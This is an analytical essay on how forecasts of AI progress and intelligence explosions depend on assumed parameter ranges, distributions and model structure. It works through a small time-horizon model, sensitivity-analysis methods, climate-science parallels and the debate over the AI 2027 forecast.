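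Chan and colleagues treat the date of the infinite milestone as the point where their model breaks down, not as a prediction. The median time to a finite milestone is much less sensitive to the range of r, because over a limited number of doublings it makes little difference whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1. For a 512-fold improvement in software, or nine doublings, the median is 21 months with the original interval, 38 months with a lower bound of 0.5, and 44 months with a lower bound of 0.45, where the infinite milestone has no finite median.

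### Scarce computation and growing computation

In Li and colleagues' equation, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research labour, even with no extra computation for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computation accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If that share stays constant, doubling the AI workforce alone multiplies research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This divides r by three and puts all their estimates below 1.

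Dividing Li and colleagues' whole interval by three would cut the chance of an explosion from 74% to about 0.3%. A much smaller correction would also leave the waiting time without a finite median, since a computation share of 19% is enough to lower the median r to 1.

How far labour can replace computation is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour and computation are substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If research needs both, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, and no explosion occurs at fixed computation, whatever the value of r.

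*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out another weakness of counting researchers: the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper separates *efficiency*, the research output from each unit of computation on automated tasks, from *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Evidence about efficiency alone may therefore give a poor estimate of the strength of the whole feedback loop.

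Growth in computation has the opposite effect and makes the forecast less sensitive to r. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord writes AI labour as computation multiplied by software efficiency. If computation keeps growing exponentially, the wait in that equation becomes:

T = (1/a) × ln(1 + a/(εg))

Here a is λ times the growth rate of computation. If computation doubles every year, the overall median falls from 27 months to 15 months with Li and colleagues' original interval, and from 23 years to 4 years if the interval's lower end is 0.5. Near r = 1, the wait now grows with the logarithm of 1/ε instead of with 1/ε, so the tail shrinks exponentially and the mean among exploding cases becomes finite. Both results require computation to keep growing at that rate throughout the wait.

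If computation keeps growing, software keeps improving even when r is below 1, and eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as computation. If r is 0.97 and computation doubles every year, software approaches 32 doublings a year, which most people would call an explosion even though the model never reaches infinity. But if experiments make up two-thirds of research input and r is 1.23 before correcting for that, software settles at about 2.1 doublings a year, down from 2.7 at the start. AI Futures Project includes growth in computation in its model's takeoff stage, where some explosions fizzle out and need more computation to reach superintelligence.

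Other industries can strengthen the feedback too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that improve one another's productivity in an economy where higher output funds more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. Because acceleration depends on the combined strength of these feedbacks, it can occur even if r for software alone is below 1.

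Delays can prevent a singularity altogether. Ord notes that each round of improvement takes time, for example to train the next AI model. Reaching infinity in a finite time requires infinitely many rounds, so the rounds must shorten towards zero quickly enough. If rounds have any fixed minimum length, the singularity never arrives, however high r is.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software would go from a thousandfold improvement to a millionfold improvement in about six months. A forecaster who adds this delay to the model gets no finite median date for the singularity, even though software still improves faster than exponentially.

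## How to test a timeline model for dependence on tails and ranges

A useful test of a timeline model changes its ranges, distributions and equations as well as its central values. A model small enough to solve by hand illustrates what each kind of change can reveal. Its inputs are the central ones from the AI 2027 model: an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025, a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and a doubling factor d. The milestone arrives when the horizon reaches a threshold of 10 or 130 work-years of 2,000 hours each. The small model omits AI's help with research.

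If the threshold is n doublings away, the geometric series from the AI 2027 model gives the wait:

Wait in months = 4.5 × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Here n is 16.3 for 10 years and 20.0 for 130 years. When d is exactly 1, the wait is 4.5 × n.

### Vary inputs in pairs

| d | Wait for a 10-year horizon | Wait for a 130-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 28 months | 29 months |
| 0.9 | 37 months | 40 months |
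| 0.95 | 51 months | 58 months |
| 1 | 73 months | 90 months |
| 1.05 | 109 months | 149 months |
| 1.15 | 262 months | 460 months |

Suppose a modeller starts with d at 0.9 and a 10-year threshold, then runs a one-at-a-time test. Raising the threshold to 130 years adds less than 3 months, and raising d to 1.05 adds 72 months. These effects sum to about 75 months, but making both changes together adds 112. The threshold looks unimportant only because the test started from a low d.

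Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers on real options, a way of valuing flexibility in investment projects. They object that one-at-a-time tests miss all joint effects, even in a model that just multiplies a price by a quantity. They also note that a tornado diagram, a popular chart that tries two values of each input, can't detect a curved relationship. The relationship between d and the wait is sharply curved here, since each further step in d adds more months than the last.

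Testing every pair soon becomes impractical. The AI Futures Model's 33 parameters form 528 pairs, and Kozlova and Yeomans note that even testing every pair misses cases where three or more inputs change. It takes fewer runs to do the one-at-a-time test twice, once from an early case and once from a late one. In the small model, the threshold adds 3 months in the first test and 39 in the second, so it needs to be tested together with d.

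### Move each end of a range

Now let d be uncertain, with every value in its range equally likely. The wait always rises with d, so the median wait is the wait at the median d.

| Range for d | Median d | Median wait, 10-year threshold | Median wait, 130-year threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.95 | 51 months | 58 months |
| 0.85 to 1.15 | 1 | 73 months | 90 months |
| 0.75 to 1.05 | 0.9 | 37 months | 40 months |
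| 0.75 to 1.15 | 0.95 | 51 months | 58 months |

Someone might raise the top end from 1.05 to 1.15 just to allow for progress slowing more than expected. With the 10-year threshold, that moves the median 22 months later. Lowering the bottom end by the same amount moves it 14 months earlier, and doing both has no effect.

A second run can show whether the longer median wait comes from the tail or the middle of the distribution. If half of the draws fall between 0.85 and 0.95 and half between 0.95 and 1.15, the range keeps its higher top end but the median wait is still 51 months. The extra 22 months therefore came from moving the middle of the distribution, which the modeller may not have intended.

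### Swap the distribution

The AI 2027 code gives Lifland's threshold a range of 1 to 14,400 months. The threshold's median is about 7,200 months (600 years) under a uniform distribution and 120 months under a log-uniform distribution, which makes every value of the logarithm equally likely. Switching from log-uniform to uniform raises the median wait only from 37 to 41 months when d is 0.9, but from 73 to 100 months when d is 1 and from 109 to 176 months when d is 1.05.

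The uniform version also gives a more than 99% chance that the threshold exceeds 10 years, although both AI 2027 forecasters had central estimates of 10 years or less. Calculating a few such probabilities is a quick way to catch a distribution that nobody believes. A lognormal whose 80% interval has the same endpoints has the same median as the log-uniform, but puts a tenth of the runs above 14,400 months.

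With a uniform distribution, the result depends on which variable is uniform. Lifland and Jurkovic's range for the first doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. The median doubling time is 5.75 months if all doubling times in that range are equally likely, but 3.9 months if all the corresponding growth rates are. With d at 1 and a 10-year threshold, the median waits are 94 and 64 months. A lognormal gives 77 months and avoids the choice of variable, because the reciprocal of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal.

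### Trim and recount the late runs

When d ranges from 0.85 to 1.15, a third of the runs have d above 1.05. The next table compares different ways of treating late runs, with the threshold at 10 years.

| Treatment | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every run | 73 months | 96 months |
| Delete the latest 5% of runs | 69 months | 88 months |
| Delete all runs with d above 1.05 | 51 months | 57 months |
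| Count those runs as never arriving | 73 months | infinite |

The last two rows treat the same runs differently, so a modeller who discards runs as unrealistic should compare both treatments.

### Change the curve

Curves with other equations can start at the same horizon and a similar pace:

| Curve | Horizon after one year | Wait for 10 years | Wait for 130 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 115 minutes | 37 months | 40 months |
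| The same, but no doubling takes less than 2 months | 115 minutes | 42 months | 50 months |
| Quadratic with the same initial pace and acceleration | 110 minutes | 50 months | 58 months |
| Exponential | 95 minutes | 73 months | 90 months |

After a year the horizons differ by at most about 20%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, but the waits for a 10-year horizon differ by a factor of two. The second row changes the original curve only slightly, by giving doublings a minimum length. The horizon then never becomes infinite, and the choice of threshold matters more because the horizon reaches the two thresholds 7 months apart instead of 3.

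### Run the model backwards

A backcast compares the model with data it should already fit. titotal used one to expose the speed-up bug in the AI 2027 model. In the same critique, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, and both are rough targets for the small model.

| Version | Horizon in April 2019 | Horizon in April 2023 | Wait for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves fitted to METR's data | 0.8 seconds | about 35 seconds | |
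| d = 0.9, first doubling 4.5 months | 1.7 seconds | 54 seconds | 37 months |
| d = 1, first doubling 4.5 months | 0.014 seconds | 22 seconds | 73 months |
| d = 1.05, first doubling 4.5 months | 0.0000001 seconds | 11 seconds | 109 months |
| d = 1, first doubling 7 months | 0.7 seconds | 84 seconds | 114 months |

A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives a horizon for 2019 that is more than 50 times too short. A forecaster can still use it, but has to claim that the pace has changed since 2019. A constant 7 months fits 2019 well and delays the 10-year horizon by more than three years, but it misses the recent acceleration. The backcast therefore tests d and the doubling time together, and can't reject a value of either alone.

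Comparing a model's predictions with new data is a stricter check. Sarma and colleagues recommend doing this for influential models as evidence arrives, through institutions independent of the organisations whose futures the models forecast. METR's chart showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours in spring 2026, when all four curves in the previous table predicted less than 2 hours. To reach 4 hours after one year, the small model needs a first doubling of about 3.5 months if d is 0.9, or 3 months if d is 1. The wait for a 10-year horizon then falls to 29 months in the first case and 49 months in the second. A year of data narrowed the gap between the two curves from 36 months to 20, but both curves can still fit the data.

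### Sobol indices

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together, but Kozlova and Yeomans don't count it as global sensitivity analysis until someone works out which inputs drove the results. The most common tool for this is the *Sobol index*, which splits up the variance of the output. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is:

Sᵢ = V[ E(Y | Xᵢ) ] / V(Y)

The analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of Xᵢ. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is the share that Xᵢ explains by itself. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, also describe a total index that includes the input's interactions:

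Tᵢ = E[ V(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ) ] / V(Y)

If the small model's threshold is equally likely to be 10 or 130 years, the shares of the variance in the wait are:

| Range for d | d alone | Threshold alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1.05 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.85 to 1.15 | 88% | 5% | 7% |

The threshold's total index is about 7% in the first row and 12% in the second, although only the range for d changed. An index is therefore doubtful if the range used to calculate it is doubtful. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) covers this kind of dependence on the assumed input distributions.

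### Capped dates and infinite means

Variance is a poor measure when some runs never reach the threshold. Suppose the small model has a 10-year threshold, a d between 0.85 and 1.05, and an independent 10% chance that progress stalls permanently. Stalled runs have no arrival date, but the program has to store a number for them, so modellers often record the last year of the simulation.

| Date recorded for stalled runs | Variance explained by stalling | Variance explained by d | Median wait |
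|---|---|---|---|
| April 2035 | 44% | 51% | 55 months |
| April 2050 | 92% | 7% | 55 months |
| April 2100 | 99% | 0.7% | 55 months |

The cap is a bookkeeping choice, but it determines how the indices rank the inputs. Moving d across its range changes the wait from 28 months to 109, whereas the stall moves the median only from 51 months to 55. Yet with the last cap, a reader of the indices would conclude that d hardly matters and that only the risk of a stall deserves research.

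Without a cap, the stalled runs have infinite waits, so the variance doesn't exist. Puy and colleagues state that the decomposition applies only if the output is *square-integrable*, meaning that its variance is finite. Software intelligence explosion models with returns near the critical value violate this condition even when every run arrives, because their mean wait is infinite.

A program will still print an index in such cases, because any finite sample has a variance, but the largest few draws will dominate that variance. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) tested a milder case, in which the outputs were very skewed but had finite variance. A few extreme values distorted the estimates in small samples, but with 100,000 samples the distortion was mild even in the worst case. If the true variance is infinite, extra runs don't help, because they keep producing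 larger extremes.

Chen and Li (2024), in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model*, found misleading results even without any infinities. Their bushfire model adds a term when the wind exceeds 5 km/h, which produces a heavy tail of fast fires. With an average wind of 4.7 km/h, the total Sobol index was 0.92 for wind and 0.10 for humidity, but two of the three other measures they tried ranked humidity first. Fixing the wind removed the heavy tail and with it most of the variance, but humidity had more effect on the speed of most fires. Timeline models that switch between regimes, such as accelerating and stalled progress, have a similar structure.

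### Measures that suit a median

The simplest alternative is the *conditional median*. The modeller fixes one input at several values and recalculates the median each time, with the other inputs still varying. Changing the threshold from 10 to 130 years raises the small model's median by 7 months if d ranges up to 1.05 and by 17 months if it ranges up to 1.15. This method gives the input's effect in months, and runs in which the milestone never arrives cause no difficulty as long as they make up less than half of all runs.

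If they make up more than half, the probability of arrival by a fixed year still works. For the end of 2029, the small model gives:

| Range for d | 10-year threshold | 130-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1.05 | 58% | 49% |
| 0.85 to 1.15 | 39% | 33% |

This measure treats a run that arrives in 2040 the same as one that never arrives. *Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles* (Sueur, Iooss and Delage, 2017) describes the usual Sobol indices as inadequate for the chance of crossing a limit, so they are a poor choice for ranking many inputs by their effect on this measure. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) proposes indices built around a chosen quantile, which could be the median, because variance-based indices describe sensitivity around the mean.

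*Borgonovo's delta* compares whole distributions:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the output's distribution when all inputs vary, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its distribution when Xᵢ is fixed. The integral measures the area between the two curves. Delta is 0 if fixing the input changes nothing, and it can't exceed 1. In the example with a 10% chance of a stall, delta is 0.9 for d and 0.18 for the stall, whether the cap is 2035, 2050 or 2100. This ranking fits the effects on the median much better than the Sobol indices do. However, a delta of 0.18 can't be converted into months, and Kozlova and Yeomans find measures of this type less intuitive than shares of variance.

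*Monte Carlo filtering* sorts the runs into two groups by their results and compares the inputs of the two groups. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) traces the idea to environmental research by Spear and Hornberger in 1980. The usual measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions of an input.

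Splitting the runs at the median shows which parameters make a run early or late. With d between 0.85 and 1.15 and both thresholds equally likely, the median is about 80 months. In the early half, 96% of the runs have d below 1, compared with 4% in the late half, so the Kolmogorov distance between the halves is 0.92 for d. The 10-year threshold makes up 54% of the early half and 46% of the late half, so the distance for the threshold is only 0.08.

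### Reweighting the runs

A large model may take hours to rerun for every new assumption. Reweighting avoids this by counting some existing runs more heavily than others. Sueur and colleagues shift the mean of one input, choose the distribution with the new mean that is closest to the original, and weight each run by how much more or less likely its input has become. They then recalculate the quantile of interest. They needed just 1,000 runs to test this on a model of a power-plant component with nine uncertain inputs, for which experts could give only upper and lower bounds.

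For the small model with d between 0.85 and 1.05, raising the mean of d by a tenth of its standard deviation (0.006) makes the median about 3 months later, which is a large effect for such a small change.

*Power-scaling*, a related method from Bayesian statistics, raises the prior density to a power α close to 1 (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021, *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*). Values of α below 1 weaken the prior, and values above 1 strengthen it. The method weights each existing draw by its prior density raised to the power α − 1, then computes the new median from the weighted draws.

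Power-scaling is of limited use for timeline models because it has no effect on a uniform prior and never gives weight to values outside the original range. Neither reweighting method can show what would happen if d ranged up to 1.15 instead of 1.05, because no existing run has a value above 1.05. The modeller has to rerun the model to find out.

The result also depends on the choice of variable, as it does with uniform distributions. Lifland's lognormal threshold has a median of 120 months. With an α of 0.9, scaling the density of the threshold in months raises that median to about 570, while scaling the density of its logarithm leaves it unchanged. With d at 1, the first version delays the milestone by 10 months and the second doesn't delay it.

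Kallioinen and colleagues warn users not to keep adjusting their priors until the warnings disappear. For a timeline model, that would mean choosing ranges to get a stable median rather than to express what someone believes.

### Upper bounds in climate science

Climate scientists had a similar dispute in the 2000s about the ends of the range for *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Many estimates began with a prior that researchers described as "ignorant", which was uniform from 0°C to some upper bound, and updated it with observations.

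The bound mattered a great deal. Observations often constrain the climate's *feedback*, the extra heat that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming, and sensitivity is inversely proportional to it. If the data can't rule out a feedback of zero, they can't rule out an enormous sensitivity either. As sensitivity increases, the likelihood then levels off above zero, so a uniform prior without an upper bound gives no valid probability distribution.

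Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, applied the same observations to uniform priors that ended at 10, 20 and 50°C. The 95th percentile and the chance of more than 6°C changed dramatically. An illustrative calculation with a feedback of 2.3 ± 0.7 watts per square metre per degree shows the pattern:

| Upper bound of the prior | Median sensitivity | 95th percentile |
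|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 2.2°C | 7°C |
| 20°C | 2.3°C | 12°C |
| 50°C | 2.5°C | 34°C |

The median hardly moves here because the observations constrain it. Many timeline models have no comparable data on d or the threshold and sample both directly from the prior range, so changing a bound moves the median as well as the tail.

Annan and Hargreaves also examined what the priors implied before any data were used. A uniform prior up to 20°C gives a 70% chance that climate sensitivity is above 6°C, far higher than most climate scientists had ever believed. When they used a prior based on an expert survey instead, the 90% interval was 1.2 to 3.6°C. They then exaggerated that prior's tails until it gave a 15% chance of more than 6°C, and the interval widened only to 1.3 to 4.2°C. This is a stronger result than a single narrow forecast because it shows how much the interval changes when a sceptic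 chooses a prior with fatter tails.

*Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (2020) called the upper bound hard to justify and said it had generally masked the problem with the unbounded prior. One of the paper's alternatives was the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, which has a long tail and no upper bound. It also has the advantage of keeping the same form whether the researcher describes sensitivity or feedback, as the lognormal does for doubling times and growth rates.

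### A structural change to an AI risk model

All the tests so far, except the change of curve, keep the model's equations. An essay by a health-economics modeller for an Open Philanthropy contest tests a structural assumption, using Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model of the risk from power-seeking AI. The model multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe but does not account for when they happen. The timing matters if researchers learn to make AI safe before the catastrophe would have occurred.

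The modeller rebuilt the calculation to simulate whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to AI safety, or another disaster such as a pandemic would come first. A program ran the simulation thousands of times with dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk. The modeller kept the probability of each step fixed at its average, so that any difference in the result would come from the structure. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

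Using only the survey's medians would have hidden this effect. The median date was between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so in a run with those dates the solution arrives too late, even though about 20% of respondents expected the solution first.

The exact size of the drop is unreliable because the new model assumes that a solution arrives all at once and removes the risk completely, and because some of the lost probability moved to other disasters. The modeller considered the new structure better only for questions that involve dates. Still, the change removed almost a third of the estimated risk, and no adjustment to the original model's probabilities would have revealed the missing assumption.

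### Assumptions beyond the reach of testing

Puy and colleagues stress that these methods measure uncertainty in the model, not in the world it describes. Sobol indices, including those for interactions, add up to 100% of the model's own variance, so none of it is attributed to a cause that the modeller left out. Before the small model included a chance of stalling, no test of d or the threshold could have shown that this chance was missing.

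The tests also can't determine which range is right. Raising the top end for d from 1.05 to 1.15 delays the median by 22 months, but only evidence about how AI handles long tasks can justify either number. Finding no sensitivity is also weak evidence that none exists. Kallioinen and colleagues say their own method can miss a problem that a different change to the prior would reveal.

Most of these tests also vary each input independently, although Kokotajlo thought that d and the threshold might have to change together. In the small model, waits range from 37 to 90 months if either value of d (0.9 or 1) can be paired with either threshold (130 or 10 years). If 0.9 is always paired with 130 years and 1 with 10 years, the range narrows to between 40 and 73 months. Running the model can show how much this pairing matters, but justifying the pairing requires an argument about what the horizons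 mean.

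## How to report the dependence

A median by itself gives no sign of how far it would move if the modeller changed one range. Readers can judge that if the modeller publishes six things with it:

- the 10th and 90th percentile dates, counting all runs
- the share of runs in which the milestone never arrives
- the two or three settings that move the median most
- the median date under each plausible value of those settings
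- which inputs are data and which are judgement
- any adjustment the forecaster made after running the model

### A filled-in example

The small time-horizon model from the tests above is a useful example. In this version, d is uniformly distributed between 0.85 and 1.05, the threshold is equally likely to be 10 or 130 work-years, and progress stalls permanently in 10% of runs. The first doubling always takes 4.5 months.

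| Item | Small model, starting in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | December 2027 |
| Median | March 2030 |
| 90th percentile | September 2037 |
| Runs that never arrive | 10% |
| Median if the first doubling takes 3.5 or 7 months | February 2029 or November 2032 |
| Median if the range for d starts at 0.75 or ends at 1.15 | November 2028 or January 2033 |
| Median if 0% or 25% of runs stall | October 2029 or February 2031 |
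| Data | Starting horizon of 15 minutes |
| Part data, part judgement | First doubling time, chosen between two measured trends |
| Judgement | Range for d, thresholds, chance of a stall |
| Adjustment after the run | None |

Replacing the first doubling time with one of METR's two measured values moves the median 13 months earlier or 32 months later, depending on which value is used. A modeller could easily leave this setting out, because it has no range and adds nothing to the spread of simulated dates. The threshold isn't among the three settings because raising it from 10 to 130 years in every run moves the median only eight months later.

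The 90th percentile is the latest arrival date in any run, because exactly 10% of runs never arrive. If 11% never arrived, there would be no 90th percentile date.

### Standards from other fields

In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a manifesto from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) ask modellers to vary everything uncertain in a model at once, including its equations, and to make the results accessible. They warn that when a number with a simple story gets most of the attention, people can overlook other estimates.

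One of their examples is the forecast of 510,000 deaths in the United Kingdom if the government did nothing. It looks accurate to two digits, but varying a single parameter in the modellers' own analysis gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. "March 2030" also looks more precise than it is. The month helps readers compare rows of the table, but a headline should give "around 2030" and the range.

Adding detail to a model doesn't stop its result from depending on a few uncertain parameters. The US Department of Energy assessed a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain with 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. Saltelli and colleagues argue that all this detail was irrelevant because one variable, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of 1,000. A timeline model with 33 parameters has a similar weakness if two of them largely determine the date.

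*Sensitivity auditing* extends these checks from the model to the whole process of building and using it. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) gives seven rules for it, including looking for hidden assumptions and checking whether someone is using the model mainly as rhetoric. It also recommends giving each important number a "pedigree", a set of scores for the quality of the evidence behind it. The score for empirical basis, for example, runs from direct measurement of a large sample to crude speculation.

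A Dutch case shows why the scores are useful. A public health institute had estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. Other researchers identified 35 assumptions behind the estimate. A group of experts, including some who had worked on the original calculation, ranked the assumptions by influence and scored their pedigree. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support. The most problematic ones were hidden in figures that the institute had taken from other fields.

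In the small model too, the best-supported input, the starting horizon, has little effect on the date, while the range for d has a large effect and rests on judgement. Figures taken from other sources can contain hidden assumptions in timeline models too. A modeller may list METR's horizons as data, but they depend on METR's choice of tasks and success curve.

*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals, government agencies and regulators could require an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis with any modelling work. Journals could do little about timeline models, because most forecasts of advanced AI appear on blogs, forums and research groups' websites, as Sarma and colleagues note. Funders are probably better placed to require the analysis.

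Sarma and colleagues also want a shared record of the parameter choices in the leading models, so that researchers can see which choices lead to different dates. They rate the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust, because surveys, markets and models all show it, but rate specific timeline predictions low in robustness because these have no track record and are very sensitive to their parameters.

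### What forecasters already publish

The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI have put interactive versions of their models online. Readers can use sliders to replace a doubtful value in seconds, as the forum commenter who set d to 1 did. But most readers will probably start from the defaults and move one slider at a time, which can hide interactions between parameters. Sliders also can't change the equations. When a critic objected that the AI 2027 forecasts assumed a software-driven intelligence explosion, Lifland replied that many simulations didn't contain one and that readers could enter values that made it unlikely. His reply addresses disputes about the values but not objections to the model's structure.

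Lifland and Jurkovic put three sets of results at the top of their forecast. Their own two had medians of 2027 and 2028, and the third, from professional forecasters, had a median of 2032. Reporting the results separately shows how much the forecast depends on who chose the inputs, which an average would hide. The three sets can still understate the uncertainty, because everyone used the same equations.

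Publishing the code also lets readers criticize the equations. titotal compared the AI 2027 write-up with the model's code, a program of about 300 lines, and found places where they didn't match. The AI Futures Project also offered bounties for criticism and paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, whose criticism led to most of the model's later corrections. A bounty doesn't guarantee a thorough check, though, since $500 is little pay for weeks of work.

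The title *AI 2027* went against this advice by giving a single year without a range. None of the scenario's authors had a median forecast of 2027, according to titotal, and the supporting model's 80% interval was more than a decade wide. On their website, the authors called the scenario a best guess and compared it to a war game, but far more people saw the year in the title than the interval.

### The dispute over weakly supported models

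Some critics of timeline models say that assumptions that nearly determine a model's result should appear at the front of a publication, not in its appendices. One reader of AI 2027 thought the model would persuade nobody who already doubted a near-term intelligence explosion, because the case for its forecast depends entirely on the arguments for its assumptions.

Lifland accepted that his forecast lacked a prominent statement of how much it relied on debatable parameter choices instead of measured trends, but he hesitated to add a disclaimer because he thought it might lead some readers to dismiss a model he considered informative. That concern justifies wording the disclaimer carefully but doesn't justify omitting it. A table of medians under different settings would help readers judge how far to trust the model without suggesting that it is worthless.

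titotal made a stronger objection. In physics, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and in titotal's view the AI 2027 model had neither. titotal had no quarrel with rough models as an intellectual exercise, but had seen people base life decisions on this one. The critique instead recommends plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty and don't backfire badly if the forecast is wrong.

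Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on what the next few decades will look like, even if they refuse to put numbers on it. The realistic alternative to a model is intuition alone, and critics can at least find the mistakes in an explicit model. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that plans should hold up under extreme uncertainty, but said that "extreme uncertainty" gives little guidance without probabilities. Equal odds of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years would call for very different plans from a serious chance of it within five years.

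Their critics replied that a flawed model can be worse than none if it looks rigorous. One cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to defend austerity in the 2010s before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Another suggested using many models, including ones where progress slows or stops, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight.

Defenders of the forecasts also complain that readers skip the dozen caveats forecasters list, and that critics then accuse the forecasters of claiming too much. A forum commenter answered that this depends on presentation, since the uncertainty would be harder to ignore in a title like "AI2027-2047". This seems right, so if readers skip caveats, forecasters need to put the range in the headline.

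An essay replying to titotal defends planning with flawed models. Its author accepts most of the technical criticism but argues that far more people underreact to AI than overreact. The life decisions the author could find, such as saving less for retirement or delaying having children, seemed to the author to be reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage if AI came late.

The author also doubts that one plan can suit every timeline in AI policy. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might join a state government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could work poorly in both cases, so even rough evidence about dates is useful. But the author concedes that a false alarm might damage policy advocates' credibility, and that nobody knows how much.

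### A decision that depends on the 10th percentile

Suppose a government office needs 18 months to build a laboratory for testing dangerous AI capabilities. If the laboratory costs c and would prevent harm worth L, it is worth having once the chance that the milestone has arrived exceeds c/L. When the cost is a tenth of the harm, the office should aim to have the laboratory ready by the 10th percentile date. The median is irrelevant to this decision, and the inputs that move the median most may be irrelevant too:

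| Change to the small model | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | March 2030 | December 2027 |
| Range for d ends at 1.15 | January 2033 | February 2028 |
| Range for d starts at 0.75 | November 2028 | December 2026 |
| First doubling takes 7 months | November 2032 | June 2029 |
| 25% of runs stall | February 2031 | January 2028 |
| d is below 1 in a quarter of arriving runs, not three-quarters | April 2033 | November 2028 |

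Raising the top of the range for d delays the median by almost three years but changes the laboratory's deadline by only two months. The critics are right that a report should state its decisive assumptions first, but which assumptions are decisive depends on the decision. For the laboratory, the decisive assumptions are the bottom of the range for d and the first doubling time.

titotal's standard is harder to apply here. The last row represents a sceptic who thinks the horizon will probably not accelerate, and even this sceptic's deadline is less than a year later. With no acceleration at all, the 10th percentile would be December 2031. To get a date that late, the office would need to be about 90% sure that growth won't accelerate, and weak evidence for acceleration doesn't justify that much confidence.

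This doesn't vindicate the modellers, because a forecaster can produce an early 10th percentile just by being very unsure. In the original version, every run with an arrival date before December 2027 has a d below 0.88, and no data support a value that low over so many doublings. Modellers who publish a 10th percentile should therefore say what the earliest runs have in common.

The argument that people need some forecast is strong, but it supports publishing the early part of the distribution more than the median. Lifland's own law school example depends on the chance that AGI arrives before the student graduates, which he put at about 10% for illustration.

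The record of corrections also looks better when judged this way. The fixes to the AI 2027 model lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 to below one half but left it well above a tenth. Someone who would act only on at least an even chance should have changed their mind, but the laboratory would have been worth building both before and after the fixes.

The case for planning with flawed models is strongest for preparations that would still be useful if AI came late. Sarma and colleagues include testing capacity among these preparations. They advise governments to base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines. For jobs and education, they would let governments respond to observed effects, provided that support such as retraining is ready in advance.

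They also warn that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. Badly designed regulation could favour large companies over startups and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. If a rule costs half as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth having only once the chance of that harm passes 50%, so the median is the right date to use for that decision.
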